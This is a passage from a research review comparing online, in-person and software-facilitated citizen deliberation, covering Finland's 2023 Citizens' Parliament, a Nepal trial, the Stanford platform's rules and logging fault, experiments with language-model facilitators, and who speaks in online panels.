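Finland's Citizens' Parliament of November 2023 was larger and longer than Nesta's trial, and it had a third arm. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, the organisers' main report to the Finnish parliament, describe how they invited 30,000 people at random and received 2,333 sign-ups. They drew participants from these by lot, balancing sex, age, education, first language and constituency. A further lottery divided the 671 people who took part into three arms:

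- 200 met at a hotel in Helsinki, with human facilitators.
- 234 met by video on Zoom, with human facilitators.
- 237 met by video on the Stanford platform, with software facilitation.

The in-person arm was smaller by design. Slides by Grönlund (2023), from six months before the event, show a plan for 200 people in person and 400 online, so the uneven numbers are not a sign that people refused to travel. It is less clear how many people dropped out of each arm after the lottery, because the counts above cover only those who took part. Gelauff and colleagues give 266 people for this event, 29 more than the report does. Their table counts everyone that the Stanford platform assigned to at least one room. If the three arms lost different kinds of people, the lottery would no longer guarantee that the remaining groups were comparable.

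The organisers kept the event the same apart from the mode. Each participant attended for one weekend in a group of about ten, received an information package, and heard nine experts in three sessions. The same facilitators worked in Helsinki and on Zoom after four training events. They were to step in only if the conversation stalled, someone dominated, someone did not take part at all, or people became disrespectful. Participants in both online arms used their cameras and real names. Every participant received €200, and those in Helsinki also got free travel, meals and a hotel room.

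The topics were four citizens' initiatives, which are proposals that parliament can consider once 50,000 people sign them. Two were about drugs and two about the cost of driving. Participants rated each from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). The averages below combine all three arms.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised rooms for drug users | 5.5 | 6.2 |
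| Legalise cannabis, with age limits | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| Abolish the diesel vehicle tax | 6.1 | 4.9 |

All four changes were statistically significant. Support for the diesel proposal fell from a majority to a minority, so the event could have changed what participants told a parliament. Herne and Grönlund report that in all three arms, people learned and their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarised. They found "slight differences" in the size of the changes, but concluded that, overall, the mode did not affect the outcomes.

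Support for each of four proposals moved in the same direction across three separate arms, which is good evidence about the direction of the effect. An organiser who ran this event only on Zoom, only with software or only in a hotel would have told parliament that deliberation makes Finns more open to liberal drug policy and less keen on cheap fuel.

The evidence on the size of the changes is weaker, because this trial has the same problem as Nesta's. In an earlier abstract for the study, Herne, Grönlund and their co-authors predicted that changes in opinion and knowledge would not differ between the modes. An ordinary significance test cannot confirm this prediction, because a study with too few participants can miss a real difference. For a rough calculation, suppose that individual changes had a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale and that *ρ* was again 0.05. The confidence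 interval for the difference between the in-person and Zoom arms would then extend almost 0.6 points either way, which is about half of the shift on cannabis and most of the shift on rooms for drug users. The trial could therefore miss a noticeable effect of mode on how far opinions moved.

### What participants learned, and where from

The Finnish organisers asked eight factual questions before and after, each with four possible answers. The average share of correct answers rose from 30% to 56%. It rose most on the medical use of cannabis, from 31% to 85%. Even afterwards, only a third of participants could name the three parts of the fuel tax.

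The information package contained the answers to six of the eight questions. On those six, the share of correct answers rose by an average of 29 percentage points. On the other two, which asked for the definitions of substitution treatment and of a category of greenhouse gas emissions, it rose by 13. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions may not have been equally hard, but people seem to have learned a good deal from reading the package, and something from the experts, from each other or from looking things up.

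All three arms received the same package and heard the same experts, and a leaflet works equally well at home and in a hotel. If most of the learning or change in opinion came from these materials, the arms would show similar results even if one of them had much worse discussions. The trial had no arm that read the package and watched the experts without discussing anything, so it can't separate the effect of the materials from the effect of discussion. A 2012 US health-care trial did have a group that only read, according to *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015), but its discussion arms differed in length and facilitation as well as mode.

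The finding that mode made little difference therefore has two explanations. Discussion may work about as well online as in person, or it may have contributed so little to the measured changes that its quality hardly mattered. The second explanation would be a problem for someone who values the panel because citizens reasoned together, but not for an organiser who only wants to know what people think once they are informed.

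### Satisfaction and the quality of discussion

The Finnish arms differed much more clearly in how participants felt about the event.

| Arm | Very satisfied | Very or fairly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| In person, human facilitator | 70% | 95% |
| Zoom, human facilitator | 46% | 93% |
| Stanford platform, software | 39% | 83% |

Grönlund and colleagues emphasise the right-hand column, where the only big drop is between the human facilitator and the software. But in the left-hand column, which comes from the report's chart of all the answers, the share of "very satisfied" participants fell by 24 percentage points from the hotel to Zoom, and by another 7 from a human facilitator to software. It seems that meeting online left many people fairly satisfied rather than very satisfied, while the software arm left more people who were not satisfied at all.

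Neither drop has a single clear cause. The in-person participants rated the whole event, which for them included a free night in a hotel. The two online arms used different video systems as well as different facilitation, so part of the difference between them could come from participants' familiarity with Zoom or from technical trouble on the other platform.

Hotel rooms explain the ratings of the discussions less convincingly. Nearly every item got its best ratings in person and its worst with software. According to the report's Swedish summary, people who met in person also improved more in understanding others' perspectives, and the mode affected how constructive and respectful the discussion was but not people's ability to form an opinion. These are participants' own judgements, and they were favourable in every arm. Across all arms, people gave 9.1 out of 10 for feeling listened to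 and 2.1 for feeling pressure to agree.

The organisers' public summary, Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, is more positive than the main report. It quotes Kimmo Grönlund as saying that the type of environment does not seem to have a significant effect on opinions or on participants' experience of the discussions. The published results match what he says about opinions, but what he says about experience does not fit well with the main report, which found a difference in satisfaction significant at p < .001. Kaisa Herne, who led the project with Grönlund, adds that software facilitation is considerably cheaper and is therefore a viable way to involve people. That may still be right, since 83% satisfaction is a good score for any public consultation, but it would mean accepting some loss of satisfaction to save money.

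Participants in both the Finnish trial and Nesta's liked meeting in person more. The Finnish participants also noticed a difference in the quality of discussion, but Nesta's did not. Nesta's ratings had almost no room to differ, and the Finnish trial had more than twice as many people, so Nesta could easily have missed a similar gap. The gap may also have been smaller in Britain, because a weekend at a hotel gives people far more time to get to know each other between sessions than a single afternoon does. Gelauff and colleagues think online events lack this informal contact. Only a trial that varied both length and mode could separate these explanations.

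Deliberation may also change how people feel about politics in general. In *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, Backström, Grönlund and colleagues set out to compare the three Finnish arms on attitudes to democracy, political trust, perspective-taking, and political efficacy, which is people's sense that they can understand and influence politics. The abstract gives no results, but describes earlier evidence on these outcomes as mixed and less robust than the evidence that opinions change. The outcomes are worth watching because the Finnish participants' own reports suggest that meeting in person was better for understanding people with other perspectives. America in One Room's most surprising long-term result also concerned political engagement rather than policy opinions.

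### Audio only in Nepal

Finland has good internet connections and a population used to video calls. Global deliberation on AI would have to include many people who lack good connections and aren't used to video calls. The closest test so far is a 2025 trial in Nepal, described in *Minipublic Nepal: Technical Report* (2026) by Mirko Reul and colleagues at the University of Lausanne and elsewhere. The researchers randomly assigned people to discuss agricultural policy in person or on the Stanford platform. The online groups used audio without video, and their final stage differed from the usual one, in which groups write questions for experts.

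Gelauff and colleagues write that the Finnish findings "mostly hold" in a setting with more technological challenges. This is encouraging because audio removes the faces and gestures that might make a video call feel like a meeting. But "mostly" implies that at least one finding did not hold, and it matters a great deal whether that was a detail or something important, such as how much people learned. Lodewijk Gelauff helped build the platform and is also a co-author of the Nepal report, so this assessment is not independent.

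The online event was a single 90-minute session. Gelauff and colleagues' table shows that 268 people spent a total of 315 hours on the platform, or about 70 minutes each, so poor connections did not stop the typical participant from hearing most of the discussion. The average doesn't show whether some people lost their connection early, and it excludes anyone who never got online.

Two features of the trial make it hard to tell what it tested. The online groups had no human facilitator, while the in-person groups presumably did, so the comparison mixes the effect of meeting online with the effect of the software. The Finnish trial avoided this problem by including a Zoom arm. A fault also kept the platform's speaking prompts from appearing on participants' screens between February 2025 and February 2026, so the online groups at the Nepal event in May 2025 lacked one of the software's main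 tools for drawing in quiet people. If they still did about as well as the in-person groups, the prompts may matter less than the platform's designers thought, or a 90-minute session may be too short for either format to have much effect.

### Earlier comparisons

Researchers studied online deliberation long before most people had used a video call. Early studies often used message boards, or text chat when people needed to talk at the same time. *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (2004), by Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Shanto Iyengar, drew on both online and face-to-face Deliberative Polling. *Online Deliberation Design* (2013), a review of design choices, cites several other comparisons, including one on civic engagement and one on whether people change their attitudes because of conformity, information or seeing another point of view.

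These studies are mainly of historical interest. Their participants had slower connections and far less practice at talking to strangers through a computer. The technology could easily have caused any worse results online in 2004, and people who did just as well online were probably an unusual group to have joined at all. The question about conformity and information is still a good one, because the recent trials show that opinions moved in the same direction in each mode, but two groups can arrive at the same average for different reasons.

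### Assemblies, willing volunteers and other gaps

Researchers can randomly assign only people who are willing to meet either online or in person. That should exclude the people to whom the choice matters most, such as a carer who could join from home but not spend a weekend in Helsinki, or someone who would travel but hates video calls. A trial can therefore measure how meeting online affects a given set of participants, but not how advertising an online event from the start would change who takes part. That effect on recruitment could be larger than any effect the trials measured.

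The trials also did not track whether changes in opinion lasted. The Finnish participants filled in one survey afterwards, and Nesta measured how far attitudes moved during a workshop. In America in One Room, much of the change in opinion had disappeared after ten months. No study has randomly assigned people to meet online or in person and surveyed them again months later, so it is unknown whether views formed in person last longer than views formed online.

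The effect of meeting online may also depend on the subject. Most Finns had heard arguments about drugs and petrol prices for years before the Citizens' Parliament. People know less about AI agents or frontier models, and may depend more on the experts and on each other to understand the questions. Nesta's workshops were about AI, but in the familiar setting of public services. None of the three trials compared groups with and without an AI model that summarises or rewrites what people say, so they provide no evidence about the effect of adding one.

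The largest gap in the evidence concerns citizens' assemblies. Nesta's workshops and the Finnish and Nepali panels each lasted between 90 minutes and a weekend, and their results come from private questionnaires, not from recommendations that members drafted together. The Finnish in-person groups did better at understanding other people's perspectives and having a constructive discussion, and drafting together would seem to depend on both. A difference that hardly affects questionnaire answers might determine whether forty people can agree on a sentence about facial recognition. A shared document on a screen might also make drafting easier and help online members produce clearer proposals.

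Testing whether meeting online changes an assembly's recommendations would be expensive because each assembly produces only one set, so the sample size is the number of assemblies. In a Deliberative Poll, every participant gives a separate answer. The 671 people in the Finnish trial would fill 16 assemblies the size of the one in Snohomish County, eight online and eight in person, and each would have to meet for weeks. Eight sets of recommendations from each mode would still be a small sample. A cheaper option is to randomly assign half the tables within one assembly to draft online for a weekend while the others draft in the room. People who don't know which drafts were written online would then judge them all. This would test online drafting among people who have already met, which is how Climate Assembly UK ended up working, but it wouldn't test an assembly whose members never meet in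 person.

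## Software in place of a human facilitator

In the Finnish trial, participants were less satisfied with software on the Stanford platform than with a human facilitator on Zoom. Organisers may accept lower satisfaction because facilitators are expensive. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found that professional meeting facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. At those rates, facilitating thirty small groups for a weekend would cost $90,000 to $180,000. Organisers can train non-professionals instead, but that takes time.

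### How the Stanford platform runs a room

A room ideally holds 8 to 15 people and has no host, human or simulated. The software runs the discussion mostly by fixed rules, which Gelauff and colleagues describe in detail.

1. **Opening.** Participants hear instructions and introduce themselves, which lets them practise with the speaking button. A recorded voice then introduces the first proposal, and a panel beside the video shows arguments for and against it.
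2. **Speaking.** All microphones start muted. A participant who clicks "Request to Speak" joins a queue that everyone can see. When their turn comes, their microphone switches on, their picture grows and a 45-second countdown starts. Anyone who wants to say more goes to the back of the queue.
3. **Interrupting.** A second button lets someone talk over the speaker for 15 seconds while the speaker's clock pauses. People mostly use it to report bad sound or ask for an urgent clarification.
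4. **Prompts.** Someone who has not spoken for 180 seconds sees a private invitation to speak. If the whole room is silent for 20 seconds, everyone sees one. Supervisors can also send prompts by hand.
5. **Moving on.** Any participant can call a private vote on going to the next proposal. It passes if more than half of those who respond agree and at least two people vote yes.
6. **Timekeeping.** Reminders appear when the group has used 90% and 100% of the time for a proposal. At 120% the software moves the group on without a vote, or at 100% if it is the last proposal.
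7. **Questions for the experts.** In the last 15 minutes, participants each submit a question, rank all of them, edit the most popular ones together and vote for two.

If a group overruns on one proposal, it has less time for the others. In a 60-minute session, the expert questions take 15 minutes and the recorded instructions about 5, which leaves about 40 for the proposals. Four equally important proposals would get about 10 minutes each. If the group spends the maximum of 12 minutes on the first, the software splits the remaining 28 or so among the other three, giving each about 9 minutes and 20 seconds.

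The voting rule counts only the votes cast, so in a room of twelve, two people could outvote one and end the discussion while the other nine ignored the poll. Since October 2024, organisers have been able to try a stricter version that requires a larger majority early in a discussion.

Abusive speech is the main problem the software passes on to humans. It scores a live transcript for toxicity and checks it against a list of words for each language. Participants can also report one another for abuse or for going off topic. The rest of the room votes on the report, and the result goes to a human supervisor. The supervisor can enter the room unseen, read the transcript, and message, mute or remove the person.

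Events usually have only a few supervisors. The November 2025 event on AI agents had 68 rooms over two sessions, far too many for a few people to follow closely. Supervisors rely on a page that lists each room with its warnings and the time since anyone last spoke.

### Ten minutes with a quiet participant

Imagine Maria is in a room of twelve people who have ten minutes to discuss a proposal on AI agents. Several people join the queue to speak in the first minute, while Maria listens. After three minutes, a message beside the speaking button on her screen invites her by name to say what she thinks. Only she can see it, and she ignores it.

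About five minutes in, the queue is empty. After 20 seconds of silence, everyone gets a prompt mentioning an argument the group has hardly discussed, that people may not notice when an agent makes a mistake. Something like this happened to Maria's sister, so Maria clicks the button. Two people clicked before her, and by the time they finish, the conversation is about something else. Maria starts to explain what went wrong, loses her train of thought after 25 seconds and clicks "Stop Speaking". The next person's turn begins immediately.

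At nine minutes, participants see a reminder to check whether they have covered all the arguments. One participant calls a vote, and seven of the nine people who respond want to move on. The speaking button stops working, but the people already in the queue can finish. The next proposal then begins, when Maria has only just worked out what she wanted to say about the last one.

The log would record that a silent participant spoke after receiving a prompt. That is partly a success, because she might have said nothing in person, but a good human facilitator would probably have encouraged her to go on when she hesitated.

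Ten minutes allows only 13 full turns of 45 seconds, about one per person in a group of twelve. Someone who joins the queue behind four others may wait three minutes to answer a remark. The queue makes it hard for one person to dominate, but it makes a quick exchange between two people almost impossible.

### What the software does and doesn't replace

Gelauff and colleagues compare the platform's features with Stanford's guidelines for human facilitators. The table below draws on their comparison, except for the last two rows, which add things that facilitators can do in a room.

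| Facilitator's task | Does the software do it? |
|---|---|
| Start with introductions | Yes |
| Keep to time and to the agenda | Yes, with timers and votes |
| Express no opinions | Yes |
| Encourage everyone to talk | Partly, with short turns and prompts |
| Make sure the group hears both sides | Partly, by displaying arguments and mentioning neglected ones in prompts |
| Keep the discussion civil | Partly, with flags, votes and human supervisors |
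| Draw out a half-formed point | No |
| Notice that someone is upset or confused | No, unless the person asks for help or a supervisor happens to see it |

How much is lost by using software depends on what a human facilitator would have done. Stanford tells its human facilitators to intervene as little as possible and not to rephrase what people say, so software replaces a small role there. Facilitators in a citizens' assembly do much more. In Snohomish County they had people try out ideas in pairs first, and in Switzerland they ran an exercise on who tends to talk more, neither of which a speaking queue replaces.

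The Finnish facilitators had a narrow job too, and the platform has a rule for each situation in which they were supposed to step in. Participants still rated the discussions run by software lower. The difference in video systems may be part of the reason, but the rules may work less well than a person doing the same job. Participants may also have valued having someone there paying attention, even if that person rarely spoke.

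A survey of 20 facilitators from the same event could help separate these explanations. In *Facilitators as guardians of inclusion?*, Huttunen asked professional and non-professional facilitators how they saw their tasks and how they rated the quality of the discussions. She compares their answers with participants' ratings and with notes the facilitators wrote during the event. The abstract gives no results. The notes may be the most useful part, because they could show how often facilitators did something the software has no rule for. Twenty facilitators are too few to show reliably whether professionals do better.

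Software's clearest addition is that it can prompt people privately, since a public invitation to speak might make Maria more nervous. It also applies the same limits in every room, whereas human facilitators may differ in how long they let a charming person talk.

The developers tried a weighted queue, which made participation slightly more equal, but early tests favoured the simple queue because people could see how it worked. This is a reasonable choice, since participants can more easily accept a rule as fair when they understand it, but it relies more on the prompts to even out participation.

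*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Stanford researchers Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, calls the platform "AI-assisted" rather than AI-facilitated because the group votes on decisions such as when to move on. The project's web page, Stanford's *Online Deliberation Platform*, lists "an automated moderator" among the features. The software runs the discussion with a queue, a clock and a poll, none of which needs AI, and uses AI only for background work such as transcription, so both labels may make it sound more sophisticated than it is.

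### Evidence that the platform works

The developers published their main comparison with human facilitators in 2023. It compared a Deliberative Poll on solar power, which 157 people in Tokyo attended on the platform in April 2020, with an earlier in-person poll in Japan on a similar topic. Gelauff and colleagues report that satisfaction was similar in the two events and describe this as parity.

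That is a weak test of the software, because the researchers compared ratings from separate events, held at different times with different people who weren't randomly assigned to them. The online event also replaced both the meeting room and the human facilitator. If people liked staying at home but missed having a facilitator, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The platform has also changed since then. In April 2020, all prompts used the same text and were less noticeable than they are now. Prompts that mention neglected arguments were added only in May 2022.

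Fishkin and colleagues go further and say that participants rate the platform as highly as events with human facilitators, or higher, but this also compares separate projects. Their study was a climate poll with nearly 1,000 participants in 104 groups and a control group that only answered surveys. All 104 groups used the platform, so the study can show the effect of the whole event but not whether human facilitators would have done better. The Finnish trial, which used a lottery, is still the better evidence.

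Since 2022, the platform has skipped some prompts at random, and comparing those cases with the prompts it delivered could provide much stronger evidence. Suppose 30% of people who received a prompt spoke within the next minute, compared with 22% of people whose prompt was skipped. That would mean the prompt led an extra 8 in every 100 people to speak.

Gelauff and colleagues explain this method but give no results from it. Even a clear result would answer only part of the question. Airtime is limited, so when Maria takes a turn, somebody else loses one. Whether the discussion improves depends on what she says and whether anyone responds.

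### A year of prompts that nobody saw

Gelauff and colleagues disclose in an appendix on software changes that, between February 2025 and February 2026, the platform logged speaking prompts as shown when participants could not see them. All six AI events that the platform hosted in the second half of 2025 fall within this period.

| Date | Topic | Country | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI for teenagers | United States | 410 |
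| July 2025 | AI and health | – | 299 |
| September 2025 | AI policies | United States | 186 |
| November 2025 | AI agents | India, United States | 535 |
| November 2025 | Frontier AI and AI wearables | India, United States | 600 |
| December 2025 | AI in public legal aid | Brazil | 226 |

Together they account for about two-fifths of all participants in the platform's eleven large AI events. The lab's description of Meta's panel on wearables lists prompting people to speak as one of the software's tasks, but nobody on that panel would have seen a prompt.

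The fault does not invalidate the opinions these panels reported. Participants still had the queue, time limits, agenda and expert sessions, and they answered the same surveys before and after. Researchers can also still use the records of who spoke and for how long, as long as they treat them as coming from rooms without prompts.

Organisers cannot claim that prompts helped to balance participation in these six events. The main tool for drawing in anyone who stayed silent throughout was missing. A supervisor who noticed a silent participant and sent a prompt by hand would presumably have seen it logged as shown and assumed it had arrived.

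The fault also affects the test with skipped prompts. If a quarter of the prompts logged as shown in the example above came from the year of the fault, those participants would have behaved like the group whose prompts the software skipped. The measured effect would then drop from 8 percentage points to 6. Researchers can avoid this by leaving that year out. They could also use that year to check the method, since its "shown" and "skipped" prompts should have had identical results and any difference would point to a problem.

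The fault lasted a year, which is worrying. If human facilitators had stopped inviting quiet people to speak, an observer would probably have noticed quickly. The software failed in every room at once, and the log that should have shown the problem was also wrong. Gelauff and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the dates, since outsiders could not have found out otherwise.

### Language models as facilitators

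Unlike a queue and a timer, a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can follow the conversation, ask Maria what happened to her sister and sum up where the group disagrees. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could keep discussions civil and participation fair among tens of thousands of people at once, a scale at which human moderators would cost too much. They want AI to support participants' thinking without making judgements for them.

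The Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes statements of common ground, does a different job. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) leaves managing speaking time to other tools or people.

Three recent experiments randomly assigned small groups to have a language model as facilitator or no facilitator. They are the study by Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft, Google DeepMind's *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), and *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026). In all three, strangers typed messages to one another for about five or ten minutes.

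| | Alsobay and colleagues | Parisi and colleagues, second study | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 groups of five | 225 groups of three | 138 groups of three |
| Task | Choose the best host city for a sports event | Divide real money among charities | Choose the best job candidate |
| Alternatives to the AI facilitator | No facilitator, a written reminder or a human | No facilitator | No facilitator |
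| Balance of participation | Everyone added a new fact in 61% of AI groups, against 39–47% of the others | No clear change in how evenly people took turns | No clear change in how evenly people contributed words |
| Outcome | No significant effect on choosing the best city | No significant effect on agreement | Best candidate in 57% of AI groups, against 33% |

Alsobay and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI can bring people into a discussion. Each participant knew only some of the facts about the cities, so a silent member could keep important information from the group. The model posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. It named a particular person in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. The most active members did not contribute more facts than usual, and most of the increase seems to have come from people who would otherwise have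 contributed nothing.

The human facilitators were ordinary study participants with brief instructions, not professionals. Everyone contributed in 47% of their groups and 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, but with 70 groups of each kind, that difference could still be due to chance (p ≈ .09). The evidence on the number of facts is stronger. AI-facilitated groups brought up about 2.5 more of the 30 available facts than groups with a human facilitator.

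The other two experiments found no improvement in balance, but they measured it differently. Parisi and colleagues calculated the variance in the number of messages each person sent. It was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with one that summarised the discussion and 2.1 with one that looked for problems such as premature agreement. In the groups without a facilitator, people sent five messages each on average, and typically about one and a half more or fewer than that. Groups of three may have had little imbalance to correct, because it is harder to stay quiet in a group of three than in a group of five.

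Even so, participants preferred having the AI facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", which may be a little harsh, since someone can feel better heard without sending more messages. But the result shows that satisfaction ratings cannot establish that participation was equal, and such ratings are most of the published evidence for the Stanford platform.

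Córdova and colleagues compared an AI facilitator that wrote to each person privately with one that wrote to the whole group. Each time someone posted, both versions used GPT-5 to decide whether to summarise, encourage a quiet member, argue for another option or do nothing. The two versions were equally good at helping groups find the best candidate. Participants rated the private one lower on seven of eight questions, and some disliked that it told each of them something different. This is only a mild warning for the Stanford platform's private prompts, because an invitation to speak is less likely to arouse suspicion than a private summary of the debate.

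It is less clear why AI helped groups choose the right candidate but not the right city. In the hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues used a newer model that intervened when it seemed useful rather than on a timer. Their task was also easier in one respect, because each person's facts favoured a different candidate, whereas in the city experiment everyone's facts pointed to the same wrong answer. Getting people to share information there was not enough to make them use it. If the AI groups had simply added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have picked the best city, but only 23% did.

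The hiring result also depends on how success was defined. A group succeeded, and its members earned a bonus, only if all three voted for the best candidate. The AI groups were much more likely to agree on a candidate, whether or not it was the best one, so part of the improvement may have come from holdouts joining a majority that was already right. More agreement is useful for a hiring committee, but a Deliberative Poll doesn't ask people to agree, so a facilitator that increases agreement could do harm there.

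The charity experiment found a more direct influence. Groups with one of the two AI facilitators gave the Global Fund for Women less than groups with none, by 3.8 percentage points for one facilitator and 5.5 for the other. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but the differences remain statistically significant after correcting for testing nine charities with two facilitators. Based on the transcripts, they suspect that the AI made unusual proposals seem more reasonable by often repeating them. The summarising facilitator also wrote more than the three people combined, 186 words to their 128.

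A model can have this effect just by choosing which remark to repeat, even if it has no opinion about charities. Stanford's platform avoids this risk because Stanford forbids its human facilitators to rephrase what people say, and its software produces no summaries during the discussion. But the platform also misses a chance to help Maria finish her point. A model could ask her an open question without restating anything, but none of the three experiments tested a facilitator that did only that.

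None of them tested a language model in a video discussion among a dozen people or compared one with trained facilitators. Typing suits an AI facilitator because participants can skip a long message. In a spoken discussion, a model that took a 45-second turn every 90 seconds would use half the time.

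## Who speaks in online discussions

Researchers also use the records of online platforms to see who did the talking, because satisfaction ratings can't show whether people took part equally.

Polletta and Chen (2011), in *Gender and Public Talk*, call public talk equal if people's social status does not affect how likely they are to take part, express opinions or have others listen to them seriously. Platform logs are good evidence of who takes part. Gelauff and colleagues explain that the Stanford software records who spoke and for how long, who was waiting in the queue, and what quiet participants did after a prompt. Transcripts can show whether people gave reasons, but it is harder to tell whether anyone listened. Researchers usually look for signs of listening by combining the logs with surveys and checking whose initial views the group moved towards.

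### Shaping Our Future

In May 2021, 664 young Americans attended a Deliberative Poll called Shaping Our Future on the Stanford platform, where software facilitated the discussions. They discussed electoral reform on the first day, and a Civilian Climate Corps and economic inequality on the second. A researcher later analysed 9,810 speeches from 116 groups of about ten people each (60 groups on the first day and 56 on the second).

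Most participants came from 35 colleges and universities, and three-quarters were studying for a bachelor's degree or already had one. This was a convenience sample, so it does not represent young Americans or the whole population. Students get regular practice at speaking in seminars, so gaps by education could be wider on a panel with more people who left school early.

Speaking time was very uneven on the first day. Participants spoke for 208 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 203. The most talkative person spoke for 1,069 seconds, or nearly 18 minutes, and 61 of 589 people never spoke. If speaking times followed an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its average, the most talkative fifth would do about half of the talking and the quieter half only 15%.

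The 45-second limit on turns did not prevent unequal speaking time, because it did not limit how many turns a person could take. The average turn lasted only about 26 seconds. Differences in speaking time came almost entirely from how often people pressed the button, and the correlation between speaking time and number of turns was 0.94. Going to the back of the queue did not stop people from speaking again right away if nobody else was waiting.

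The poll took place before the fault that hid speaking prompts, but also before the developers added prompts about neglected arguments. A newer version of the software might be better at getting quiet participants to speak.

### Gaps by gender, race and education

The researcher measured how long people spoke, how many turns they took, how many of their speeches contained an argument for or against a proposal, and how formal their language was. A program called DeliBERT identified the speeches that contained arguments, and it matched human judgements almost as well as human coders did. Another program scored formality, raising the score for articles and prepositions and lowering it for pronouns and adverbs.

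The table shows the estimated difference for each group on the first and second day, holding the other characteristics constant. It compares men with women and White participants with everyone else. Both education columns use students working towards a bachelor's degree as the comparison group.

| Measure | Men | White participants | Bachelor's degree or more | Less education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
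| Speaking time | +34%, +54% | +22%, +27% | +30%, +54% | +5%, +26% |
| Turns | +27%, +33% | +22%, +24% | +28%, +42% | n.s., +27% |
| Speeches with reasons | +19%, +33% | +24%, +22% | +20%, +37% | n.s., +20% |
| Odds of formal language | +22%, +15% | n.s., n.s. | n.s., n.s. | −31%, n.s. |

*n.s. = not statistically significant*

Men, White participants and people with degrees all spoke more, as critics of deliberation would expect. On the first day, men spoke for 34% longer but gave reasons in only 19% more speeches, so they made roughly 10% fewer speeches with reasons per minute of speaking time.

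Less-educated participants were much more likely to stay silent on the first day. For a woman of colour, the model's estimated probability of never speaking was about 6% if she was studying for a bachelor's degree and 19% if she had less education. Yet less-educated people who spoke on the second day took more turns than the bachelor's students. They may have felt more comfortable by then, or had more to say about inequality than about voting systems.

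These estimates are less precise than they look. The model for speaking time assumes that the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is about equal to the average, but it was about 200 times as large. The published 95% confidence interval for men's extra speaking time on the first day runs from 33% to 36%, and a rough correction widens it to about 15% to 55%. Men almost certainly spoke more than women, but the 5% figure for less-educated participants could easily be due to chance.

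Gender, race and education together also explained only 2–3% of the variation in speaking time. Knowing someone's background would therefore hardly help to predict who would talk for 18 minutes, and a talkative woman could easily speak for longer than most of the men in her group.

The poll had no groups with human facilitators, so it can't show whether the software caused these gaps or reduced them. Siu found no significant gap between men and women in five earlier polls, four of which were held by live audio. This suggests that meeting online does not always produce one.

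### Did the talkative people win?

The researcher then asked whether groups moved towards the initial views of their more advantaged members. Each group discussed three or five proposals, giving 460 group-proposal pairs. If background made no difference, groups should move that way in about half of these pairs.

Groups moved towards the views of White participants in 52% of cases, men in 55%, and people with more than an associate's degree (a two-year college qualification) in 48%. The highest figure was 58%, for White men with the most education. The researcher concludes that advantaged participants did not consistently dominate, much as Luskin and colleagues found.

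That seems right, although groups moved towards men's views in 248 of 448 cases, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about one time in 40. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study tested eleven combinations of advantages and a group's results on different proposals are not independent. Men may have had a slight advantage, but a large one is unlikely.

Confident people might also have more influence, whatever their background. The researcher used an average of the four measures to identify the most vocal quarter of each group, then calculated how far everyone else's initial opinion was from theirs. If vocal members put pressure on the others, people who started further away should have moved towards them. This happened clearly on only one of eight proposals, ranked-choice voting. On another, about giving vulnerable communities priority in the Climate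 Corps, a larger gap was associated with lower support.

Less-educated participants responded differently on three proposals. They seemed to move more towards the views of vocal members on a wealth tax and a regional minimum income, but in the other direction on funding the Climate Corps. With 32 such comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance. The wealth tax result remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so it deserves a follow-up in a more representative panel.

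### The Community Forum

Shaping Our Future took place only online, so it can't show whether people would have spoken more equally in person. The Community Forum, a randomised trial for a US health agency in 2012, allows that comparison. Participants considered whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or society should set some limits.

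For *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015) recruited 1,774 people from four areas, of whom 1,338 took part. They randomly assigned people to a discussion or to reading materials alone, then assigned each person in the discussion group to a method they were willing to try.

*Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* uses the transcripts to measure how evenly people spoke. Its main measure is the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. It runs from 0, where everyone says the same amount, to 1, where one person does all the talking:

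G = (*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1) − 2/(*N*(*N* − 1)*x̄*) × Σ *PᵢXᵢ*

Here *N* is the number of people, *x̄* is the average number of words per person, *Xᵢ* is the number of words person *i* said, and *Pᵢ* is that person's rank, with 1 for the most talkative. If four people say 400, 300, 200 and 100 words, the index is 0.33. If they say 500, 250, 150 and 100, it is 0.43.

| Method | Participants | Gini index for words | Rise in correct answers |
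|---|---|---|---|
| One two-hour session in person | 309 | 0.35 | 12.5 points |
| Two and a half days in person | 98 | 0.45 | 17.2 points |
| Mixed: two sessions in person, message board between them | 292 | 0.37 in person, 0.70 on the board | 11.6 points |
| Online: four 75-minute audio sessions | 262 | 0.44 | 10.7 points |
| Reading only | 377 | – | 8.1 points |

The paper calls the online audio groups "on par" with the in-person ones for equality between individuals, which is generous. The online groups' index was close to that of the longest in-person method, which had groups about twice as large, but significantly worse than those of the two in-person settings with groups of similar size.

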